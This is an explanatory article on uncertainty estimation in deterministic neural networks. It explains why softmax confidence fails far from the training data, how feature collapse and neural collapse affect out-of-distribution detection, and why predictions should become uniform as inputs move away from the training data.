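# Feature collapse and distance-aware uncertainty in deterministic neural networks

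## How could a single network tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each class in its training data. It does this for any input of the right size, including one that belongs to none of the classes. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The network can only answer "cat" or "dog", and ordinary training doesn't prevent it from giving either answer with high confidence. Uncertainty estimation is a branch of machine learning that aims to detect such cases so that a person or a backup system can take over.

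Deterministic uncertainty methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs with a single pass through one network with fixed weights. Most aim for distance awareness, meaning that uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the training data. Their main obstacle is feature collapse, in which a trained network maps a novel input to the same internal representation as a familiar one. No calculation on that representation can then tell the two inputs apart.

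### Features and the output layer

It helps to write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)). The feature extractor h comprises all the layers up to the last one, and it turns the input x into a vector of numbers, the features. The output layer g turns the features into a prediction. In a standard classifier g is small. It computes one weighted sum of the features for each class k, called a logit:

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

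It then applies the softmax function, which converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence.

Nearly all of the computation happens in h, and g receives only h(x). If two photographs have the same features, they get the same probabilities and the same value of any uncertainty score computed from those features. The network can therefore detect an unfamiliar input only if h gives it unusual features and the output layer (or a replacement for it) converts that unusualness into uncertainty. The softmax layer fails to make this conversion even when the features are unusual.

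### Ambiguity and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the training data didn't cover it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both with a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. More training digits would not settle which one the writer meant. A picture of a shirt should produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Adding labelled clothing to the training set would remove this uncertainty.

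The distinction between them is less firm than the examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and its features. For example, a sharper scan might show a serif that separates the 1 from the 7, in which case the apparent noise was actually missing information.

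Still, the distinction is useful in practice, for example when choosing which images to label. The best choices are images with high epistemic uncertainty, because the network learns little from labels for illegible digits. A single vector of class probabilities cannot distinguish the two cases, since an even split between "1" and "7" might come from an ambiguous digit or from a picture of a shirt.

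### What softmax confidence measures

An even split for the shirt would at least be a warning, but the network often does not produce one. A small example shows why.

Suppose there are two classes and h produces a single feature t, with logits t for class A and −t for class B. The logits differ by 2t, so the softmax probability of class A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2t)). The decision boundary, where the classes tie, is at t = 0. Suppose also that every training example has a t between −1 and 1.

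At t = 0.05, well inside the training data, the confidence is only 0.52. It rises to 0.88 at t = 1, the edge of the training data, and to 0.998 at t = 3. At t = 10, nine units past the last training example, it is within about two billionths of 1. Confidence would have to fall outside the training data to identify unfamiliar inputs, but here it rises.

The formula contains no term for where the training data lie. The same is true with more features and classes, where the log of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is proportional to the distance of h(x) from the boundary between them. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that softmax confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary and not on distance from the data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) had already illustrated the two-class case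 in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* with a point far outside the training range that the softmax assigns to one class with probability 1.

The toy case generalises to whole networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that use the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in one. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening and the confidence tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that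 no two classes have identical slopes within a region.

The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues still tested the idea by scaling up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1. They then forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images.

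### How researchers test a detector

Natural images from an unfamiliar source are a fairer test than inflated noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. Researchers train a network on one dataset, then show it held-out images from that dataset mixed with images from a different one, the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They give every image an uncertainty score and measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

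The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.7. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one OOD image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

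Confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is far too high as a probability, because detection depends only on how the inputs rank. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. The same confidence scores separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits scored even higher.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10 there are two standard opponents:

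- SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, serves as "far" OOD. Its images look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.
- CIFAR-100 serves as "near" OOD. It has the same kind of small photograph but different classes, some of them close relatives: Liu and colleagues mention its pickup trucks, set against the trucks of CIFAR-10.

These labels describe how the images look to people, and a network's confidence may not follow the same pattern. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on SVHN and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. It was more confident on SVHN's house numbers than on the CIFAR-100 images, which look more like its training data. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.850 for SVHN and 0.856 for CIFAR-100.

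Despite its AUROC of 0.85, that network accepts 78% of the unfamiliar SVHN images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

The other common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), assesses calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, the gap for that bin is 0.10. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

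A network can have a low ECE and still be unable to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor which ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, it assigns 10% to every class and is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from any other dataset is 0.5. ECE also can't be meaningfully computed for a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, because none of the network's possible answers are correct. Researchers instead use the original test images with blur or noise added, which keep their true labels.

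### Why plain softmax scores better than it should

Softmax confidence can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones better than chance. Across the datasets and architectures that Pearce and colleagues surveyed, its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for a score unrelated to novelty. Modifications designed to capture uncertainty typically added only one to five percentage points. Any method in this field has to beat the softmax baseline.

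Pearce and colleagues attribute the performance to two properties of trained networks. First, training places the classes in clusters at nearly even angles in feature space, well away from the decision boundaries, which leaves a large low-confidence region in the middle. Second, the network's filters respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An image without those patterns activates the filters weakly, or in combinations that are rare in the training data, so its features tend to land in that middle region. In terms of the toy example, most unfamiliar images end up near t = 0 and few at t = 10.

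The arrangement of a network's output weights can affect how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, even when accuracy barely changes. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three digit classes, with the output weights either free to train or frozen in various arrangements. Accuracy stayed around 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing images was high only when the weights were trained or fixed at even angles.

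This tendency isn't guaranteed to hold. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and got an AUROC of 0.80 for distinguishing that text from tweets. The AUROC fell to 0.61 for weblogs, which are more like newspaper text.

### Ensembles, dropout and their cost

The best-known remedy uses several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained M networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, and averaged their probabilities. They recommended M = 5. The networks agree on the training data because they all fit it, but they may disagree on other inputs, which signals epistemic uncertainty.

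Disagreement also separates the scrawl from the shirt. Write H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The standard score is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

For the scrawl, every member assigns probability 0.5 to "1" and 0.5 to "7". The average prediction and each member's prediction both have 1 bit of entropy, so the score is zero. For the shirt, suppose half the members assign all their probability to "1" and the other half assign all of it to "7". The average prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but each member's prediction has zero, so the score is 1 bit.

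Monte Carlo dropout gets multiple predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani left it on after training, ran each input through the network several times with different units switched off, and computed the average and spread of the predictions. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single fixed set.

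Liu and colleagues compared both with an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, using ten networks for the ensemble and ten passes for dropout:

| Method | ECE, clean images | ECE, corrupted images | AUROC, SVHN (far) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 |

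Most of the gain is in calibration. Using ten times the computation raised AUROC by about two points on the near pair and essentially not at all on the far pair, where dropout did slightly worse than the plain network. However, these AUROCs are based on the confidence of the averaged prediction and ignore disagreement between members. But Liu and colleagues stress that averaging has a limit, because if every member is confidently wrong far from the data, the ensemble is too.

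In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, memory and storage of one network, which becomes prohibitive when a single training run already takes a lot of computation. Dropout needs only one training run, but it requires repeated passes through the network for every prediction, and it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. Repeated passes may not be feasible on a phone or in any system that must respond in real time.

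Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need only one network and one pass. Such a method has to measure unfamiliarity by where h(x) lies relative to the training features, and some output layers can do this. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose outputs are sums of bumps centred on the training points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. A Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose variance grows away from the training points, behaves similarly. Either would fix the toy example at t = 10, but it could not detect a novel input that h places among the training examples, at t = 0.8. Pearce and colleagues found that this kind of overlap explains more of softmax's failures on image benchmarks than extrapolation does.

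## What is feature collapse, and why does ordinary training cause it?

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives distinct inputs, in particular a novel one and a familiar one, the same features (total collapse) or nearly the same features (partial collapse).

### A worked example

Suppose each input is a point (x₁, x₂). Training points in class A have x₁ near −1, and those in class B have x₁ near 1. In both classes, x₂ varies between −1 and 1 and is unrelated to the label. A classifier can then label every training point correctly using only the feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

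A new input at (1, 8) lies at least seven units from every training point, but its feature is 1, the same as that of a training point at (1, 0). The two points are 8 units apart in input space but have zero distance between them in feature space. The output layer computes g(1) for both, so it assigns both to class B with the same probability.

More layers after h, or an ensemble of output layers that share h, can't separate the two inputs either, because they receive only h(x). Randomness in g doesn't help, since the two inputs would get the same distribution of answers. Recovering x₂ requires the input itself or the output of a layer before the one that dropped it.

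In practice the loss of information is often partial. Suppose h(x) = (x₁, 0.001·x₂), which maps the new input to (1, 0.008) and the training point to (1, 0). They are now 0.008 apart, while the gap between the classes is 2. A score could still detect the new input by dividing the distance in each direction by the spread of the training features in that direction. If x₂ is spread evenly, the new input is about 14 standard deviations out. But such scores usually add a small constant to each variance for numerical stability, and a constant of 0.001 reduces the 14 to about 0.25.

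### How training discards information

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, this loss is higher if x₂ affects the logits. A class B point whose logit for B exceeds its logit for A by 2 has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. If x₂ raises this gap by 1 for half of such points and lowers it by 1 for the other half, the losses are 0.049 and 0.313, which average 0.181. Training therefore reduces the influence of x₂ on the logits.

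The output layer could achieve this by giving x₂ a weight of zero, which would leave x₂ intact in the features. But other parts of training also remove x₂ from h. One is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight doesn't help lower the loss, nothing counteracts the shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent shrinks such a weight by 0.005% per step. About 2% of it is left after 78,000 steps, or 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

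*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the training images, trains the network to ignore framing and colour. The output layer also has only one weight vector per class, so the loss gives the features no training signal in any other direction.

Some losses make feature collapse worse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* identifies feature collapse under LogitNorm, a loss designed to reduce overconfidence, and adds a term based on feature distances to counter the collapse.

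None of these mechanisms involves novel inputs. The loss does not rise when h maps (1, 8) to the same point as (1, 0), because (1, 8) is not in the training set.

### Collapse in deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning trains h together with a Gaussian process output layer, using an objective that favours collapse, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Adding the output layer therefore does not ensure that h keeps inputs apart.

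A Gaussian process relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. Here it compares features, giving 1 for identical ones and values near 0 for distant ones. Let K be the matrix of similarities between all N training points, y the vector of their target values, and σ² the variance of the noise in those values. Training maximises the log marginal likelihood, which up to a constant is

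−½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

The log-determinant term is a complexity penalty, and the other term measures how well the model fits the data.

For two training points with similarity s and noise variance σ² = 0.1, the matrix K + σ²I has 1.1 on its diagonal and s elsewhere, so its determinant is 1.21 − s². The log-determinant penalty is 0.19 at s = 0, −0.92 at s = 0.9 and −1.56 at s = 1. It is therefore smallest when the two points have identical features. With σ² = 0.01, the penalty at s = 1 is −3.91, and it decreases without bound as σ² approaches zero. Training can also reduce σ², which is a learned parameter.

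The data-fit term limits which points can merge. If the two targets are 1 and −1, yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y rises from 1.8 to 20 as s goes from 0 to 1, and this increase far outweighs the gain from the log-determinant. If both targets are 1, it falls from 1.8 to 0.95, so both terms improve. The objective therefore favours merging points that share a label. An ordinary Gaussian process can't merge points because its data points are fixed, whereas in deep kernel learning h can move them.

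The general proof builds on an earlier result by Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk. Once training has found the best overall scale for the kernel, the data-fit term equals −N/2, so training can increase the likelihood further only by reducing the complexity penalty. The likelihood has no upper limit if h can map data points arbitrarily close together. In practice, the network's limited capacity keeps the likelihood finite.

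This argument applies directly only to training points, because K contains no others. Whether h also merges novel inputs depends on how it merges the training points. The simplest way to merge (1, 0) with (1, 0.9) is to ignore x₂, which merges (1, 8) with them too. A more complex h could merge the training points and still keep (1, 8) separate, but nothing in the objective favours it. The proof also assumes regression with Gaussian noise, while the best-known evidence comes from classification.

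### The evidence on CIFAR-10

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated feature collapse by training a network on two classes that form round blobs in a plane, then passing a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained feature extractor squashed the plane onto a single line, and a marked point from an empty region landed on top of one class. A constrained extractor kept the relative distances between points. The constraint combined spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

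They also tested two deep kernel learning methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the unfamiliar data:

| Method | AUROC, unconstrained VGG-19 | Accuracy | AUROC, constrained Wide ResNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 93.6% | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 93.7% | 0.958 | 95.6% |

The unconstrained SV-DKL model classified almost 94% of familiar images correctly but detected house numbers no better than chance. Accuracy on familiar images therefore doesn't reveal the problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that the likelihood of familiar test data, a common way to score uncertainty estimates, doesn't reveal it either.

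However, the comparison changed the architecture along with the constraint. VGG-19 is an older design without residual connections, and the Wide ResNet is more accurate. An ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax layer and no constraint reached an AUROC of 0.932 in the same study, 0.027 below the best constrained model. Most of the jump from 0.498 to 0.959 could therefore come from the architecture. A Gaussian process on an unconstrained Wide ResNet would have separated the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

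The type of Gaussian process also matters, since the two methods scored 0.498 and 0.876 with the same unconstrained architecture. Both methods approximate the full training set with a small number of reference points, but SV-DKL restricts these points to a grid. The table shows that a network can be accurate and still fail completely at detection, but not how much of that failure the constraint corrects.

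### Neural collapse

Neural collapse has a similar name but is a different phenomenon. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in classifiers that they kept training after the training error had reached zero. Write μ_c for the mean feature vector of class c, μ_G for the mean over all training features, w_c for the output layer's weights for class c, and C for the number of classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, define its four properties as follows:

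- **NC1:** The features of each class shrink towards μ_c, so the variance within each class goes to zero.
- **NC2:** The vectors μ_c − μ_G become equally long and as widely separated as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes means about 96 degrees.
- **NC3:** Each w_c comes to point in the same direction as μ_c − μ_G.
- **NC4:** The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

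Full neural collapse takes prolonged training, but the trend towards it appears much earlier.

Neural collapse is about how training features cluster and feature collapse is about where novel inputs land, so either can occur without the other. If h maps all of class A to −1, all of class B to 1, and the novel input (1, 8) to 5, the classes have collapsed completely, but the novel input is easy to detect. If instead h(x) = x₁ and the values of x₁ in class B range from 0.2 to 1.8, the class B cluster is loose, but h still maps (1, 8) to the same feature as (1, 0).

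The two are related because both involve losing differences between inputs. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use one as a proxy for the other. At each layer they divide the variance within classes by the total variance, and they treat a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of feature collapse. In their example, a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a mouse. The mouse's features differ clearly from a cat's in the middle layers, but the difference has almost gone by the last layer.

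They therefore attach a separate uncertainty model to a middle layer. Among the layers with a ratio above 0.2, they pick the one where assigning each image to the nearest class mean is most accurate. With this addition, a VGG16 network performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalization. This suggests that the information is often still present partway through a network. But the ratio uses only images from the training classes, so it is indirect evidence about where the network will map an image of a mouse.

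### Do tight clusters help or hurt?

Compressing each class into a smaller region of feature space makes a novel input less likely to land in one by chance, but it may also pull novel inputs into those regions. Experiments support both effects.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that tightening feature clusters worsened out-of-distribution detection. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra loss term that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. The detector combined the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distances by the spread of the training features, with two other signals. CenterLoss raised a measure of cluster compactness from 2.5 to 7.5 and accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%, but it lowered the average AUROC over SVHN, part of CIFAR-100 and random noise from 0.9483 to 0.9366. Ray suggests that over-tight clusters leave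 less room between the classes or make the estimate of the features' spread unreliable.

This is weak evidence, partly because each figure comes from one training run. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, the average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the other version varies as much, two independent runs would typically differ by about 0.012 by chance, which is about the size of the reported difference (0.0117). Ray also trained the detector's final stage on noise and 5,000 SVHN images, so only the CIFAR-100 images were of a kind the detector had never seen. On those images, the AUROC was lower with CenterLoss (0.8955) than without it (0.9079).

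The evidence that tighter clusters help comes from more runs. In *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) trained 15 ResNet-18 networks with L2 normalization, which divides each feature vector by its length, and 15 without it. They trained each network for 60 passes through CIFAR-10 and scored inputs by their feature density. Normalization cut the NC1 measure, which is lower for tighter clusters, from 2.69 to 0.17. The mean AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.938 on SVHN and from 0.824 to 0.881 on CIFAR-100. The worst network's AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.848 to 0.924. With a larger ResNet-50, the mean hardly changed on SVHN but rose from 0.837 to 0.894 on CIFAR-100.

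Normalization changes more than the tightness of clusters, so they also tested neural collapse directly. They took 15 partly trained networks and trained them further, using measures of neural collapse as the loss. After two passes through the data, AUROC had risen by 0.038 on average, compared with 0.008 under the ordinary loss. But after five passes, nearly all the networks were doing worse than at their peak. No measure of neural collapse correlated directly with AUROC. These results suggest that some tightening raises AUROC but too much lowers it, so a study's result could depend on how tightly clustered its networks' features are at the start.

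Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found benefits on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They inserted two layers before the output layer and fixed their weights in the equal-angle pattern of NC2. They measured detection by FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Fixing the two layers instead of training them lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 74% to 65%, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets. Tightness, as measured by NC1, doesn't predict detection on its own, because a single fixed layer produced an even lower NC1 of 0.375 but an FPR95 of 87%.

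In that study, the tight features were better for detecting that an image was new but worse for working out what it showed. When Harun and colleagues trained a new classifier on them to recognise unfamiliar classes, its error rate was 66%, compared with 42% for one trained on the looser features from before the inserted layers.

Several detectors use tight clusters. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, observed that the features of familiar inputs, once μ_G is subtracted, lie near the weight vector of the predicted class. The features of unfamiliar inputs tend to lie away from these vectors and closer to the origin. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, a score based on both patterns reached an AUROC of 0.944 on SVHN, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence. They found that clustering-based scores are weaker when the clusters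 are loose, as in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

Kim and Yoon also found that familiar inputs are close to one class mean and far from all the others, while unfamiliar inputs are at more even distances from the class means. *NECO* reports that the features of unfamiliar inputs become closer to perpendicular to those of familiar inputs as training proceeds. If unfamiliar inputs move away from the class directions in this way, tight clusters make them easier to detect.

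It also matters which part of the feature vector training compresses, because directions can cluster tightly while length still indicates how familiar an input is. Under full neural collapse, all features have nearly the same length, so length reveals little about an individual image. In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) normalized the features during training but recorded their length before normalization. The loss then does not depend on length, so minimizing it does not require equal lengths. Each update also pushes a feature vector at right angles to itself, which makes it slightly longer. Haas et al. argue that images with common features end up with longer vectors. With length as the only score, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.974 on SVHN and 0.887 on CIFAR-100.

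### Networks trained on a single domain

The experiments in favour of tight clusters use training sets with very different classes, such as the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, but many practical systems are trained on a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that such systems are especially prone to collapse. The features that mark an image as an X-ray don't help distinguish one disease from another, because every training image has them.

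They formalise this with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They split the input x into class features x_y and independent domain features x_d, and write z for h(x). They model training as minimising

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where y is the label and β sets the balance between compressing the input and predicting the label. They prove that if z minimises this quantity and keeps everything relevant to the label, then I(x_d; z) = 0. The reason is that any information about x_d increases I(x; z) without increasing I(z; y). The result holds for ideal compression, which, as they acknowledge, real training may not reach.

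In their experiments, detectors built on networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images. They also compared two ways of using pretrained networks across a set of single-domain datasets:

| Network | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the single domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
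| DINOv2, pretrained on varied images and left unchanged | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The unchanged network almost always recognised images from another domain, but it was worse at spotting new classes within the domain. Yang and colleagues therefore propose using both networks, with the unchanged one as a first filter. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the retrained ResNet-50 had clearly kept some information about the domain, and its collapse was only partial.

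Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this compression using the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. If the variance is split equally among k directions, the effective rank is k. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the features had 2,048 dimensions. The exceptions were a dataset of rock photographs, at about 62 times the number of classes, and one of waste photographs, at about 13 times. Images within a single class vary a lot in both datasets, so a network can't discard that variation without losing information it needs to classify them.

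They call the geometry of neural collapse "catastrophic for OOD detection", which seems to contradict the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The variety of the training data could explain the difference. To separate aeroplanes from frogs, a network needs features that respond to broad differences in content and texture, and these features also respond to many unfamiliar images. Features that separate two types of tissue may not respond to a photograph of a street at all. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies varied how tightly the features cluster on both kinds of data.

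Pretraining does not prevent feature collapse. When Yang and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on a single domain, its effective rank fell and its FPR95 tended to rise. On the six most compressed datasets, the features of unfamiliar images still extended further outside the main class directions than those of familiar images in 28 of 30 tests. As with the factor of 0.001 in the worked example, the difference exists but is too small for ordinary distance scores to use.

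To restore the missing directions, they then trained the network to also predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't distinguish the classes. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 tests, and the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score for images from other domains fell by about 13 percentage points on average, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the claim that discarded directions cause the failures. But DINOv2 also adds information learned from varied images outside the single training domain, which may account for some of the gain.

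## Why should uncertainty grow with distance from the training data?

Preventing feature collapse keeps novel inputs apart from familiar ones, but it doesn't determine what a network should predict for the novel ones. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) use decision theory to answer this question in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, and Liu and colleagues extend the argument in their 2022 paper. They conclude that a network should give every class the same probability on inputs outside its training domain, and that it therefore needs to measure how far an input is from the training data. They prove the first claim under strong assumptions, but they infer the second without proving it.

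### The worst case outside the training domain

The argument needs a way to score predictions. ECE is unsuitable because a predictor that ignores its input can get a perfect ECE. Liu and colleagues instead use strictly proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One of these is the Brier score. If a network gives probability p_k to each class k and the correct class is y, its score is

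(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{k≠y} p_k²

The aim is a low average score over every input the network might receive. The training data show how labels behave only inside the training domain, however many examples there are. For example, users of a weather chatbot can type anything, and more weather queries would not teach it how to handle other topics.

Liu and colleagues therefore treat prediction as a game against nature. The model chooses its probabilities p, and nature chooses the true label probabilities p* that make the average score S as bad as possible. Nature must match the training data inside the domain but can do anything outside it. The model looks for

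min over p of [ max over p* of S(p, p*) ]

Nature can choose separately for each input outside the domain, so the problem can be solved one input at a time. With ten classes, three possible predictions score as follows:

| Prediction | Score if "truck" is correct | Score if another class is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All probability on "truck" | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 on "truck", the rest split evenly | 0.28 | 1.17 |
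| 0.1 on every class | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The uniform prediction scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 whichever class is correct. Every other prediction has a worse worst case. The score equals 1 − 2p_y + Σ p_k², where p_y is the probability given to the correct class. The sum of squares is at least 0.1, and an uneven prediction gives some class a probability below 0.1. If that class is correct, the score is above 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9.

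The result also holds for the log score, which is the cross-entropy loss used in training. The uniform prediction has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, while a fully confident wrong answer has infinite loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove a general theorem in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Under broad conditions, the prediction with the lowest worst-case expected loss is the one with the highest entropy among the distributions considered possible, with entropy defined to match the scoring rule. If every distribution is possible, that is the uniform distribution. They don't advocate planning for the worst case, and they caution that all such approaches have problems of their own.

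The argument also assumes that every input has one of the K labels. For inputs that have none, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier, a uniform prediction is useful only as a signal to abstain.

### Combining the learned and uniform predictions

Inside the domain, the model should use what it learned. Write p_in(y|x) for the learned prediction and π(x) for the probability that x belongs to the training domain. Liu and colleagues give the optimal prediction as

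p(y|x) = π(x) · p_in(y|x) + (1 − π(x)) · 1/K

Suppose a ten-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. If π(x) = 1, the combined prediction for "cat" is still 0.95. If π(x) = 0.2, it falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27, and if π(x) = 0, it is 0.1.

The proof splits inputs into those inside the domain and those outside it, so it covers only the cases where π(x) is 1 or 0. For values in between, the mixture is slightly worse than optimal. At π(x) = 0.2, nature has to give "cat" a probability of at least 0.19. If the learned prediction splits its remaining 0.05 evenly among the other classes, then by the theorem of Grünwald and Dawid the best prediction is 0.19 for "cat" and 0.09 for each other class. Its worst-case expected Brier score is 0.891, compared with 0.898 for the mixture. Both predictions still depend on π(x).

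### From domain membership to distance

The formula takes π(x) as known, but a real network has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues reason that this requires a good notion of the distance between an input and the training data. They call a model distance-aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as entropy or predictive variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND))

Here X_IND is the training domain and v is a monotonic function. The distance d(x, X_IND) is the average of d_X(x, x′) over training inputs x′, where d_X is a "suitable" metric for the data. The definition literally allows v to be constant or decreasing, but uncertainty is clearly meant to rise with distance.

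They describe distance awareness as a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates. But the theorem shows only that π(x) is necessary, and distance is one of several ways to estimate it. A model could also learn it directly. *ContraMap* (2026), a method for mapping a robot's surroundings, adds an extra "uncertainty" class for locations away from the observed data. In the simplest version, half the training examples are real, with density p(x), and half are noise with a constant density q. The ideal probability of the extra class is q / (q + p(x)). With q = 0.1, it is 0.10 where p(x) = 0.9 and 0.91 where p(x) = 0.01. This probability usually rises with distance because the density of real data usually falls, but the model never computes a distance.

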